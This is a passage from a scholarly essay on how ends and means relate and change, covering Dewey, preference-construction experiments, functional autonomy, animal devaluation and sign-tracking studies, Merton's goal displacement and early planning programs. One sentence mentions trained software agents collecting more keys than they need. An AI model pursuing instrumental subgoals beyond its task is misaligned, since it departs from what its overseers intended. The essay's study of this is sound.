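The philosopher Joseph Margolis objected that selective systems are just feedback systems, so even inorganic things would have values. Pepper replied that the first claim was "exactly true", and avoided the consequence by limiting the word "values" to docile behaviour in humans and perhaps animals. He did not identify any further difference between a person and a thermostat. Perry had been more open about choosing how to use the word. He said it would not be nonsense to call the thermostat's set temperature good, but he preferred the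 narrower use because it was more convenient.

### Reading a goal off behaviour

People can pursue things that do not exist. An alchemist may spend thirty years looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance supposed to turn lead into gold. If a goal had to attract its seeker as a magnet attracts filings, his search would be impossible. Tolman and Pepper avoid this difficulty because they place the cause of the search in the searcher, and the alchemist's desire does exist.

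It is harder to say what makes the alchemist's search a search for the stone. Finding the stone would end it, but so would finding a convincing fake. On Tolman's definition, it could therefore seem that the alchemist only wanted to believe he had succeeded. Likewise, a hungry cat that swallowed a rag and stopped feeling hungry would have fulfilled its purpose, so "food-getting" would be the wrong name for that purpose. Perry's appeal to expectation helps because the alchemist expects the stone to turn lead into gold. We can show him that the fake doesn't and see whether he starts searching again. If he does, he wanted more than the belief.

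A goal may also be possible in principle but never reached. Suppose the cat's cage has no working latch. Tolman can say that the cat has an unfulfilled purpose until exhaustion ends it. Perry's criterion is harder to apply, because the cat has no successful act to learn. Perry could reply that the cat would learn if the cage had a latch, and an experimenter can fit one to check. Nobody can run that check on an inventor trying to build a perpetual-motion machine. Pepper's view that acts can be correct by degrees has an advantage here, because if the inventor keeps the designs that run longer and discards the others, we can infer his standard from his choices even though no machine will meet it.

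The most common difficulty is that behaviour fits several goals at once, as in Tolman's main example. Thorndike reported that the kitten paid little attention to the food and seemed "simply to strive instinctively to escape from confinement". Tolman quotes this description and still calls the adjustment "food-getting", though he also says that the cat struggles in order to get out. In this cage the way out is also the way to the food, so any act that serves one goal serves the other. Eating afterwards doesn't show which goal the kitten had, because a hungry animal that had wanted only to get out would eat too.

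An experimenter could separate the two goals by putting the food inside the cage. A kitten that wanted only food should eat and settle down, while one that also wanted to get out should go back to clawing at the bars after eating. The experimenter could also let a hungry kitten learn to use two loops, one that drops food into the cage and another that opens the door onto an empty yard. The loop it comes to pull first would show which result matters more to it at that moment.

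Even a kitten that eats and then settles down may have wanted food, or only relief from hunger. Telling which would require ending its hunger without food, for example by filling its stomach with something that doesn't nourish it.

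## Ends revised in deliberation, from Dewey to the present

Tolman's frightened cat stops seeking food without reasoning about whether food is worth the bruises. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that ends also change through reasoning, and that they ought to. As a pragmatist, he judged ideas by what happens when people act on them, and he judged ends the same way. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he attacked the view, which he traced to Aristotle, that an end lies outside an activity and the agent only has to find a way to reach it.

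Dewey thought that activity comes before ends. People throw and shoot on instinct, notice the results, like some of them and try to get those again. Later they set up targets, because aiming makes the throwing more interesting. He called a foreseen result that guides present action an "end-in-view". A sailor steers by the stars without hoping to reach them, and even when he reaches harbour, he will turn to some other activity.

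For Dewey, an end-in-view is incomplete until the person has worked out the means. People had long wished to fly like birds, but he says this was only a fancy, not yet an aim, until they had studied how a bird stays up although it is heavier than air. This use of "aim" is stricter than the ordinary one, since a person who studies birds in order to learn to fly is already acting for the sake of flying before she knows how to do it.

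Dewey also objected to fixed ends because a person who focuses on one result he likes can lose sight of the others, just as a finger held close to the eye can hide a mountain. He agreed that only results can justify a means, but he insisted that all of them count. Even if a lie would save a man's soul, for example, the damage it did to trust would count too.

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey made the point with a comic tale by the essayist Charles Lamb. Villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and they keep burning houses to get more. Dewey thought their behavior would not be absurd if the pork's value didn't depend on what it took to get it.

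### The walker and the ditch

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains the argument through a woman who is walking to a lake when a deep ditch stops her. She thinks "I need to jump across" or "I need to build a bridge". Each thought is a first description of both the problem and its solution, and from it she can work out what to check next, such as how far she can jump and whether there is a log nearby. If all goes well, she ends up with a complete plan to drag a log to the narrowest part of the ditch and walk over it.

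So far her goal of reaching the lake has guided her thinking. But the only log long enough is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a fall would injure her seriously, so she decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. In another version, she notices a hungry-looking bear on the far side. The bear is a danger she would face after crossing rather than a risk of the crossing itself, but it also leads her to stay where she is.

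Dewey concluded that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before learning what its means require and what follows from reaching it. This is hard to dispute as advice, since nobody should resolve to reach a lake whatever it takes before seeing what lies in the way. It is less clear that a walker's end changes when she learns what lies in the way.

### The same walk with fixed values

A fixed utility function can explain her choice, just as it explains why the courier robot gives up an errand that would drain its battery. Suppose that an afternoon at the lake is worth 10 to her, staying on this side is worth 0, and an injury is worth −40. Crossing carries a 30 percent chance of injury, and she would reach the lake either way. The expected value of crossing is then

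$$10 + 0.3 \times (-40) = -2$$

so she stays. When she set out she expected an easy walk worth 10, and the same numbers explain why she left home. All she has learned is a probability. She would cross if the risk were below 25 percent, and on a sturdier log with a 10 percent risk, crossing would be worth $10 - 4 = 6$. The bear changes nothing final either, because she never wanted to be at a lake with a hungry bear. As for Lamb's villagers, they are absurd because they keep destroying houses that they also value.

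We could find out whether the lake itself has lost value by offering her another way to reach it. Suppose there is a safe bridge so far off that the effort of walking there would offset 8 of the lake's value. If the lake is still worth 10 to her, she will go, because she gains 2. If the sight of the ditch has spoiled the lake for her and it is now worth 5, she will go home. Dewey proposed a similar measure. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, quotes him as saying that the value a person attaches to an end shows in the care he devotes to its means, and not in what he says about it. Her choices give only limits on the lake's value. Walking to the bridge would show that it is worth at least 8 to her, and refusing the log shows that it is worth no more than 12.

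The fixed-utility reply has content only if she has the utilities beforehand and would reveal the same ones however we asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic notes in *The Construction of Preference* that we can represent somebody's preferences as maximising utility only if they stay the same when we describe the options or ask the question in different but equivalent ways.

Dewey replied that people often don't have the numbers beforehand. He granted that deliberation has to start from things a person already cares about, but he thought people settle how much each one counts only by deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who usually puts durability and low price above style but now needs a suit for job interviews. He may give style more weight because it will impress employers, and durability less because he will wear the suit only once. He may also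 expect to care more about style when he is richer, and buy for those future tastes.

Much of this example fits fixed values. Impressing employers and wearing the suit once affect only how useful the suit is, and a constant wish for a better job explains why they matter. Fixed values also fit a case in *Educational Values*, a chapter of Dewey's *Democracy and Education* (1916), where a man who has just eaten prefers music to food and a starving man prefers food. Music after dinner and music while starving are different complete outcomes, so one utility function can rank both. In the suit example, the man's future tastes are harder to explain with fixed values. He has to decide how much to count tastes he doesn't yet have, and his old priorities may not settle the question.

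The walker, similarly, may never have compared a broken leg with an afternoon by the water. Suppose that before deliberating she would have accepted any figure from −20 to −50 for the injury. The value of crossing could then be anything from $10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 4$ down to $10 - 0.3 \times 50 = -5$, so her earlier preferences don't determine whether she should cross. If she imagines months on crutches and settles on −40, she gets the −2 of the first calculation, but she arrived at −40 only by deliberating. She has filled a gap in her preferences, which is closer to specification than to valuing the lake less.

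A follower of Hume could say that she always minded injury that much and discovered it by imagining the crutches. Dewey would have disagreed about the starting point because, according to Jennifer Welchman, he rejected the idea that our passions "give" us values. In his view, liking or disliking something is an event, like having a sensation, and we have to interpret it before it can guide us.

### Ratings that move with the choice

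If people only discover weights that they already had, their answers may become more accurate as they deliberate, but there is no obvious reason for those answers to shift towards the option they are about to choose. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) tested for such a shift in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*. They asked 80 students to imagine that they were waiting for job offers. The students rated the desirability of features that an offer might include, such as a private office or a long commute, and how much weight they would give to office, commute, salary and holidays.

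After an unrelated task, the students read job offers from two firms. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but low pay and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered $40,800 a year and more holiday, but a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. The researchers also placed one firm in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and varied which was which. Most students chose the firm with the good location, 92 percent when it was Splendor and 72 percent when it was Bonnie's Best.

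The students then rated the features again. Those who chose Splendor now rated its good points higher relative to those of Bonnie's Best than before, and those who chose Bonnie's Best moved the other way. The weights moved in the same direction for everything except salary. Surprisingly, a difference in location led to different ratings of private offices, though location has no bearing on how pleasant a private office is.

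The shift might have been a way of justifying a choice already made. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 80 other students, without the difference in location. They told the students that one firm might be about to close its vacancies, told them to put off deciding, and collected ratings during the wait. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers favour Splendor, the desirability ratings of students who later chose Bonnie's Best went from −0.07 at the start to −0.22 during the wait and −0.27 after the choice. Among those who chose Splendor, the ratings were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11, which did not differ significantly. So only the students who chose Bonnie's Best provide evidence that ratings move before the decision.

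Simon and colleagues explain the shift as a loop. A person's ratings of the features make one offer look better, the growing preference for that offer raises the ratings of its good points, and this continues until one offer is clearly ahead. Ordinary fluctuation could also produce part of the shift. Somebody who happens to mind commuting more today will tend both to choose the offer with the short commute and to rate a short commute highly, even though the choice didn't affect her rating. Fluctuation is a less plausible explanation for the experiment in which location decided most of the choices.

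The shifts mostly did not last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the procedure with 28 students and found that a week later the desirability ratings no longer differed significantly from their starting values. The pattern for the weights was less clear. On a scale from 0 to 8, the weights of the dimensions that favoured the student's choice and of those that counted against it both started at 5.7. Just after the choice they were 5.9 and 4.57, and a week later they were 5.16 and 4.75. Most of the gap had closed, but the weight of the drawbacks had hardly recovered.

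In a further experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, desirability ratings returned to their starting level within 15 minutes in three of the four groups. The exception was the group that chose Bonnie's Best.

Both papers may have a flaw. The questions asked at the moment of choice named the employer, as in "At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle", but the starting questions and the later ones in the follow-up did not. Students may have rated the cubicle together with the good salary that came with it, which would produce a shift that disappears when the wording changes back. Simon and colleagues doubt that this could move the ratings of every feature in the predicted direction. The exceptional group is better evidence for their view, because its ratings still favoured Bonnie's Best when the questions no longer mentioned the firm.

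These results support Dewey in that the weights people report are not fully settled before they choose. They give little support to his stronger claim that appraising things lastingly changes what we prize. The shifts strengthened the students' existing preferences and did not reverse them, and a short commute is mainly a means to comfort or free time, which the students may have valued as much as ever. The jobs were also imaginary. Simon and colleagues expect more lasting effects when the features are new to the person, as when first-time parents compare pushchairs.

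*Positive Illusions* (2005) describes two year-long studies of graduating students who were looking for real jobs. The students thought their preferences had been more consistent than their stated preferences actually were. This doesn't show why the preferences changed, since people learn a lot about jobs during a year of applying for them. But it makes a person's claim that "I wanted this all along" weak evidence that an end stayed fixed.

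### Objections to the continuum of means and ends

Besides arguing that we should examine ends and means together, Dewey thought that every end is also a means to something later. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he called means and ends "two ways of regarding the same actuality". Critics have objected that the relation between them is not symmetrical. The walker's wish to reach the lake explains her wish to drag the log, but not the other way round, and she needn't value the two equally. The log, which she leaves at the ditch, also isn't part of her afternoon by the water in the way that the first movement of a sonata is part of the piece.

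Critics have also accused Dewey of confusing a goal with the plan for reaching it. If the walker's complete end were "reach the lake by this log", she would lose that end whenever the log broke, and looking for another log would count as adopting a new end. It is simpler to say that she has kept her end and revised a subgoal. Dewey could answer that she has to judge whether the whole walk is worth taking, including the log and the risk. That is true, but she can do so and still want only part of the walk for its own sake.

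It is also unclear whether Dewey had any place for final ends. McDonald argues that Dewey refined the idea of intrinsic value rather than abandoning it, and cites his remark that people pursue ends because they believe the ends have "an intrinsic value of their own". In *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, Richardson (1998) thinks Dewey struggled with the role of final ends for most of his career and never settled it. Richardson adds that fixed ends are compatible with much of what Dewey observed. People always deliberate in particular situations, but the ends they form there could all be local versions of a few permanent human goods.

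Aristotle's regress arises here too, since we judge one thing by another and have to stop somewhere. Dewey accepted that every deliberation stops at something the person simply holds dear, but held that she can question that thing on another occasion. These claims are consistent, because a person can question each of her ends at some time without ever questioning all of them at once. But they leave open how holding something dear gives her a reason she can use in reflection. In 1961 Eames asked what principle connects immediate valuing with the thinking that follows it, and whether Dewey had adequately explained it.

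### Making a vague end definite

Later philosophers defended reasoning about ends without giving up the distinction between ends and means. The Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai contradicted Aristotle in the title of his paper *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). He argued that choosing a means usually involves weighing ends against one another, because each possible means affects other things the person cares about. Aristotle's doctor also weighs ends when he chooses between rubbing and a hot bath, and doing so need not change any of them.

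David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76), focused on ends that are too vague to weigh. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to decide what would count as one for her before she can look for means. If the means are difficult, she may have to specify the end again. Suppose she settles on a week of walking in the mountains but finds that all the huts are full. If she decides to spend the week sketching in a nearby town instead, she has changed what the holiday consists of rather than just found another way to have the same one.

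Richardson developed this into a general account in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Specifying an end means adding details, such as when, where, how and with whom, so that whatever satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. This requirement distinguishes specifying an end from replacing it. Someone who wants "an interesting holiday" can specify that end as "a week of sketching", but changing it to "a week of overtime" would presumably replace it.

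The same requirement leads to the main objection. Walking and sketching both satisfy the original end, so that end gives her no reason to choose one over the other. If she chooses sketching because it is cheaper, she is acting on her wish to save money, which may have been fixed throughout. If she has no further reason, her choice is arbitrary. Either way, she seems not to have reasoned her way to a new end.

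Richardson answers that she can ask which specification makes her ends fit together best. Suppose she also wants to be closer to her father, who can no longer climb but likes to draw. A week of sketching with him serves both ends, and it may change her idea of being close to him from regular phone calls to doing something together. She is then making both ends more definite at once, so neither is a fixed standard for judging the other.

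But requiring ends to be coherent still leaves many options. A miser and a monk may both have fully coherent ends, and a person can remove a conflict by dropping whichever end is inconvenient. Starting from the ends she already has narrows the options, since most coherent sets of ends are very far from hers. But several may be equally close, and coherence gives no reason to prefer one of them. Specification is best supported as an account of how reasoning can limit what an end becomes, without always settling it.

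### Choosing and learning new ends

Specification needs an end to start from. In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz asked how someone could rationally acquire a final end that she did not have before. He answered that people have some ends, which he called "maieutic" after the Greek word for midwifery, that they can achieve only by coming to have other ends. For example, a school-leaver who wants a vocation and enrols in a nursing course gets one only if she comes to care about nursing.

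Choosing nursing is therefore a means to having a vocation, but nursing itself need not be a means to that end. If she looked after patients only to have something to do, she would not yet have a vocation. We can apply the devaluation test by supposing that she inherits a fortune, makes many friends and no longer feels she needs a vocation. If she still wants to nurse well, nursing has become a final end, even though she had a further reason for adopting it.

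Hume could accept much of this, because the wish for a vocation came first and served as the standard for choosing. Schmidtz does not need to deny that some ends are unchosen. His account adds that an end chosen by an older standard need not continue to depend on it. Ten years later the nurse may turn down work that would suit her better, because she now cares about her patients rather than about having the most suitable vocation.

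A more practical difficulty is that people can't start caring about something just by deciding to. The school-leaver can choose to attend the course, but whether she comes to care about nursing depends partly on what happens there. She may also be unable to judge beforehand what is good about nursing.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who act before they fully understand the value they are pursuing. One of her examples is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear what others value in it. She may attend partly to please a teacher or get a good mark, but she would think the class had failed if she got nothing else from it. Callard calls reasons of this kind "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a better reason the student doesn't yet grasp.

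Callard's account is meant to avoid a dilemma. If the student's old values fully justify her new love of music, she seems only to have found another way to get what she already wanted. If they don't justify it, the change seems to have happened to her without reason. Callard answers that learning to value something is a gradual activity, and that we have to understand its early steps through the value the student is coming to see. The practice shows her whether music satisfies an existing wish, and it also teaches her what there is to want.

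But the student's later approval cannot be enough to justify the change. A man who takes up gambling to please his friends may also come to love it and see his earlier indifference as ignorance. Dewey's account of taste provides a stricter test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a connoisseur differs from a novice who likes the same thing because she can identify the features she likes and has enough experience to be confident that learning more about it would not spoil her liking. The music student may one day meet that standard, but the gambler is unlikely to if he has not yet counted his losses.

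## Means that become ends in people and animals, since 1918

Mill's miser came to want money for its own sake because he had so often used it to get other things. He didn't intend this change, whereas Callard's music student sets out to acquire a new end. Twentieth-century psychologists wanted to know how common changes like the miser's are and what produces them. At first they argued from everyday cases, and later they ran experiments, mostly on animals.

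In *Dynamic Psychology*, the American psychologist Robert Woodworth (1918) distinguished mechanisms, which carry out acts, from drives, which set mechanisms going. A hunting dog's readiness to catch prey is a drive. It makes the dog stalk and chase, and it explains why a dog that loses the trail searches for it instead of stopping. But Woodworth thought this drive was itself a mechanism that had become active and was stimulating others. He concluded that almost any mechanism, once aroused, can supply its own drive.

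Woodworth was arguing against the psychologist William McDougall, who traced all human activity to a short list of instincts such as fear, curiosity and self-assertion. Woodworth objected that, on McDougall's principle, a man who becomes a teacher to earn a living must do everything in the classroom for money, and his interest in his pupils is an illusion. McDougall had admitted, like Mill, that earning money can become an end. Woodworth replied that it is even more common for an accountant to become interested in accounting.

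Woodworth's main evidence was absorption. People learning to type get stuck at a low level until they become absorbed in the typing, and a performer who can't stop thinking about impressing the audience may break down. So while people are doing something, they have to stop thinking about the motive that made them start. This is good evidence about attention but weaker evidence about ends, since a pianist who forgets about her fee while she plays may still refuse to play next week without one. Woodworth says only that people must care about the result for its own sake "for the moment".

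### Functional autonomy

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned Woodworth's suggestion into a theory of personality. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a grown tree no longer lives off its seed.

Some of his examples come from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. A mother looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours and the law, but in time comes to love him. She stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal and a drain on her savings.

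Of the three, the workman is the most likely to have acquired a new end. He gives up earnings to do good work, and a fixed routine can't explain his behaviour because each job requires him to do different things to get a good result. He may do good work to respect himself, but even then he is no longer doing it for the wages or praise he started with. The mother's case is similar. The sailor's is weaker, because Allport says only that he "may have" come to love the sea through earning a living. If he enjoyed sailing from the first day, he started with two ends and has kept one. All three are illustrations rather than case histories, so nobody can check what these people cared about at the start.

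Allport's animal evidence is better documented but shows less. In one experiment, rats trained on a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after a short path became available, even once they had learned the short one. These rats were still running to a goal at the end of the path, so they had at most kept an inferior means. To show that they valued the path itself, an experimenter would have to find that they ran it when there was no goal at the end, or that they learned something new to reach the path.

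In another experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a solution that dries to a film. A month later the rats were still making many extra cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no irritation. Molluscs that burrow with the tide kept up the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. In both cases the behaviour outlasted its cause. But James's sign of a purpose was that an animal varies what it does to reach a result, and these animals did not, so their behaviours are habits or bodily rhythms.

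McDougall had raised an objection to Woodworth that also applies to Allport. If mechanisms turn into drives, the most practised skills should motivate us most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for its own sake. Allport answered that a skill motivates us in this way only while we are still learning it. A learner driver is eager to drive, but once driving is automatic, he does it only to get somewhere. He thought interests such as science and art last because nobody ever perfects them. Allport presented this as a correction of Woodworth, but Woodworth had already written that a mechanism becomes a drive when it is effective and not yet fully automatic.

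Allport's answer conflicts with his own evidence. A rat's run down a familiar path is about as automatic as a habit gets, so by his rule it should have no drive of its own. The rule is also hard to test unless we can measure how perfect a skill is without asking whether the person still enjoys it. Otherwise we can explain any loss of interest by calling the skill perfected, and any lasting interest by calling it imperfect.

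### Slow extinction

David McClelland replied to Allport in *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon* (1942). Extinction, the weakening of a learned response when the reward no longer follows it, can take a long time, especially if the reward came only now and then. A motive that seems independent may therefore be one that has not yet died out.

This fits much of the animal evidence. The rats kept to the long path only "for a time", the molluscs kept their rhythm for days, and Allport says that the report on the ear-cleaning rats leaves open whether the habit was permanent. The reply fits the sailor less well. A response extinguishes when the animal repeats it without reward, but the sailor is now a banker and no longer goes to sea, so his longing could last for decades without contradicting McClelland. The test would be to send him back to sea, without wages, for several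 years. If he still wants to go after that, either the sea has become an end for him or it gives him some other reward, such as excitement. Even in the second case, a new end has replaced that of earning a living.

Pepper used the term "independence mutation" for the change that occurs when an act that depended on a drive becomes independent of it. He treated this change as a problem for his theory of selective systems. If the drive both powers the act and sets the standard for it, it is puzzling how the act could continue without the drive, or what would then count as doing it correctly.

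In *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, Perry described the stages by which a means becomes an end. At first a person performs a subordinate act only for what he expects from it. If the act is difficult or drawn out, or he has to repeat it, he becomes interested in the act itself, though this interest still depends on his original interest in the result. The new interest may then become independent and may finally replace the original.

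### Chimpanzees with tokens, raccoons with coins

Perry's animal example comes from J. B. Wolfe's experiments on chimpanzees, reported in *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936). Wolfe taught the animals to put poker chips into a vending machine, which released grapes. They then lifted a weighted lever to earn chips almost as readily as they did to earn grapes. Perry adds that they hoarded chips when the machine was unavailable.

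The chips had clearly acquired value for the chimpanzees, but it seems they were valued only for the grapes they bought. In Wolfe's experiment, a blue chip bought two grapes, a white chip one and a brass chip none. The chimpanzees came to prefer the blue chips to the white ones and to neglect the brass. If they had wanted chips for their own sake, the exchange rate should have mattered less. Hoarding doesn't show that they wanted chips for their own sake either, because a chimpanzee that expects the machine to come back has a good reason to save. A chimpanzee that wanted the chips themselves and no longer cared about grapes would keep hoarding after the machine had gone for good.

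Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertising. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described teaching a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it in a box for food. The raccoon was slow to let go of the coin and would rub it against the inside of the box first. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the box for seconds or even minutes. This behaviour got worse with time, although it delayed the food. Pigs that had learned to carry wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began to drop them on the way and push them about with their snouts. One pig took about ten minutes to carry four coins about six feet.

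Habit doesn't explain this well, because the trainers had rewarded the animals for depositing the coins, never for rubbing them. Nor does a mistaken expectation, because holding on to a coin had never brought food sooner. The Brelands noticed that raccoons handle food in much the same way when they clean it, and that pigs root for food with their snouts. They concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards an animal's instinctive ways of getting food.

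The animals had become attracted to the coins in a way that interfered with eating, but this attraction depended partly on hunger. When the Brelands made a pig hungrier, hoping that it would hurry, it rooted more. If the coin had become a separate end, a hungrier pig should have been more likely to leave it for food.

### Levers and spoiled food

Unlike Wolfe and the Brelands, Adams and Dickinson changed the value of the food in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind without requiring any work. Then they paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, until the rats avoided that food. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food.

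Rats that had learned to avoid the food they used to earn pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. Because no food came during the test, the rats could not have learned by pressing that the lever now led to something nasty. They must have combined their knowledge of which food the lever produced with their knowledge that this food was now bad, which means that lever-pressing was still a means to the food.

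In another paper, *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams varied the amount of training. After he devalued the food, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less. Rats with 500 rewarded presses still pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued, even though they had also learned to avoid the food. Other researchers later found that prior exposure to amphetamine can have the same effect after only a little training, so extensive training isn't always necessary.

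An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever after it has lost interest in the food may be doing so out of habit, triggered by the lever. If so, this is not an independence mutation, because the rat no longer presses for food and pressing has not become an end in itself.

A rat may also press because it hasn't learned how much the food is worth to it in its present state. In one experiment, researchers trained full rats to press for an unfamiliar food, then tested them when hungry, again without delivering any food. Hunger made the rats press more only if they had already eaten that food when hungry and so had learned how good it was then. Likewise, the rats in another of Allport's examples, which learn a habit when hungry and keep performing it when full, may be relying on a value they learned when hungry.

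### Drawn to the signal

*A Selective Role for Dopamine in Stimulus–Reward Learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) shows more directly that an object can acquire value of its own. A lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a cup, whether or not the rat had touched the lever. Some rats still ran to the lever and gnawed it (sign-tracking), while others used it only as a signal and went straight to the cup (goal-tracking).

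Both sorts of rat had learned that the lever predicted food, but their brains responded differently. As training went on, the burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning about rewards, moved from the pellet to the lever in the sign-trackers but not in the goal-trackers. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track. Learning that a cue predicts food is therefore separate from becoming attracted to the cue.

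In an earlier study, Robinson and Flagel (2009) let both sorts of rat poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. The sign-trackers poked more. Habit can't explain this, because they had never practised the act before and learned it in order to get the lever.

Even so, the lever in these experiments was a signal and not a means, since nothing the rat did to it produced food. How much the lever's attraction depends on the food is also uncertain. After Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) devalued the food, rats visited the cup less but approached the lever as much as before. Other laboratories have found that devaluation does weaken sign-tracking under some conditions. This kind of attraction might explain why some trained software agents collect more keys than they need, but so might habit.

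### Three explanations of persistence

Habit, acquired value and an outdated expectation can each keep an animal pursuing a means, but they lead to different predictions about two tests.

| Explanation | The animal learns, away from the lever, that the food is no longer worth having | Only an unfamiliar act will now produce the lever or token |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It still presses when it sees the lever | It does not learn the act |
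| Acquired value | It stops if the value was borrowed from the food, and continues if the value is independent | It learns the act |
| Outdated expectation | It stops | It learns the act only while it still expects good food to follow |

The experiment with the unfamiliar food distinguishes habit from an outdated expectation, because tasting the food away from the lever was enough to change how hard the rats pressed. Robinson and Flagel's nose-poke test distinguishes habit from acquired value, and Wolfe's experiment with coloured chips tests whether acquired value still depends on what the object can be exchanged for.

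Adams's overtrained rats had already learned to avoid the food, so they were probably not mistaken about its value, though they may have lost track of which food the lever produced. His experiment can't show whether they pressed the lever out of habit or because they had come to value pressing it for its own sake. Most researchers prefer the habit explanation because it assumes less, but to test it they would have to hide the lever and see whether the rats will learn a new action to get it back.

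### Attempts to train habits in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported that people, like rats after 500 presses, can become insensitive to the value of their food after a few days of practice. They had people press buttons for snacks for either one day or three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but those with three days did not.

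*Shifting the Balance between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to produce the effect. Two experiments repeated the snack study, two had people press keys to avoid something unpleasant, and one had people respond to pictures for rewards, some of which later became worthless. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the change in value in any of the experiments.

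In a joint study by four laboratories, Pool and colleagues (2022) again found no overall effect of the amount of training. They saw a hint that people with little stress became more habitual with practice, while highly stressed people responded habitually from the start, but only when they explored the data afterwards, so this needs a separate test. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that many people who persist have misunderstood the instructions, which is another reason to doubt that persistence in such tasks reflects habit.

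Hardwick and colleagues (2019) suggest why habits may be hard to see. They had people spend four days practising which key to press for each symbol, then changed some of the keys. People pressed the new key when they had enough time, but often pressed the old one when they had to respond very quickly. They still prepared the old response out of habit, but normally replaced it before acting.

These results make it less likely that repetition alone explains the behavior of Allport's workman, who has plenty of time to notice that he could cut corners. But they don't rule it out, since a few days of pressing keys is far less practice than twenty years at a trade.

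### Officials and their rules

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in organisations, which he called the displacement of goals, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office needs its staff to apply rules reliably, so it trains them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires, as a margin of safety. It also rewards caution with promotions and pensions. In time, officials come to care about the rules for their own sake and apply them even where this defeats the rules' purpose.

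Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone there with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag.

A ruling like this doesn't show what the officials valued. One may have thought it absurd but feared a reprimand if he made an exception, so he used the rule as a means to keeping his job. Another may have believed that exceptions lead to favouritism, and applied the rule to serve the law's purpose as he saw it. Merton's account applies to an official who would insist on the rule even if his superiors allowed an exception and he could see that it would do no harm. Merton gives a plausible reason why offices would produce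 such people, but we can't tell from this case alone whether they had produced one here.

Perry adds that such a change can be for better or worse. A public servant's ambition may grow until he no longer cares about the public, but a doctor who first practised for money may come to be moved by his patients' suffering. To judge either change, we need a standard other than the person's original end.

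### Means fused with ends

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues propose more generally, in *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), that a person comes to do something for its own sake when she associates it so closely with its goal that doing it feels like achieving the goal. This association, which they call fusion, comes in degrees. They expect an activity to fuse with a goal more easily if the two have often gone together, if the goal follows quickly, if the activity serves no other goal and if nothing else serves that goal. Someone who relaxes only by gardening, and gardens only to relax, should come to enjoy gardening for itself more than someone who also gardens to save money on vegetables.

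Unlike Allport's theory, this one predicts which means are likely to become ends. Woolley and Fishbach (2018) tested the prediction about timing by offering people a bonus for a task, either immediately or after a delay. Those who expected an immediate bonus found the task more interesting, and more of them continued it after the researchers removed the bonus. This counts against the common view that rewards always make an activity feel more like a mere means.

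But a means can fuse with its end and still depend on it. If the gardener enjoys gardening because it feels like relaxing, her enjoyment may fade once she has no need to relax, whereas on Allport's theory it should survive. The bonus experiments measured persistence only briefly after the reward ended, and McClelland's slow extinction could produce the same result over that period. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow people for months after the original goal had stopped mattering, while they continued the activity without the reward.

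## Subgoals in computer planning, since 1957

Kruglanski's gardener comes to enjoy gardening because she so often relaxes by doing it. In the first planning programs, by contrast, a step gained no value of its own, however often the program took it towards the goal a programmer had set. We can therefore use these programs to see how subgoals help and mislead an agent whose end stays fixed.

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve many kinds of problem by one method. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the method, means–ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal and picks out the most important difference. It then looks for an operator (an action that turns one state into another) that reduces this difference.

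Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the program can apply it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell (2010) gives the example of a flight, which a plane can make only if it is at the departure airport. If the preconditions hold, the program applies the operator and compares the states again. If one doesn't, the program makes it a subgoal and goes through the same cycle to achieve it.

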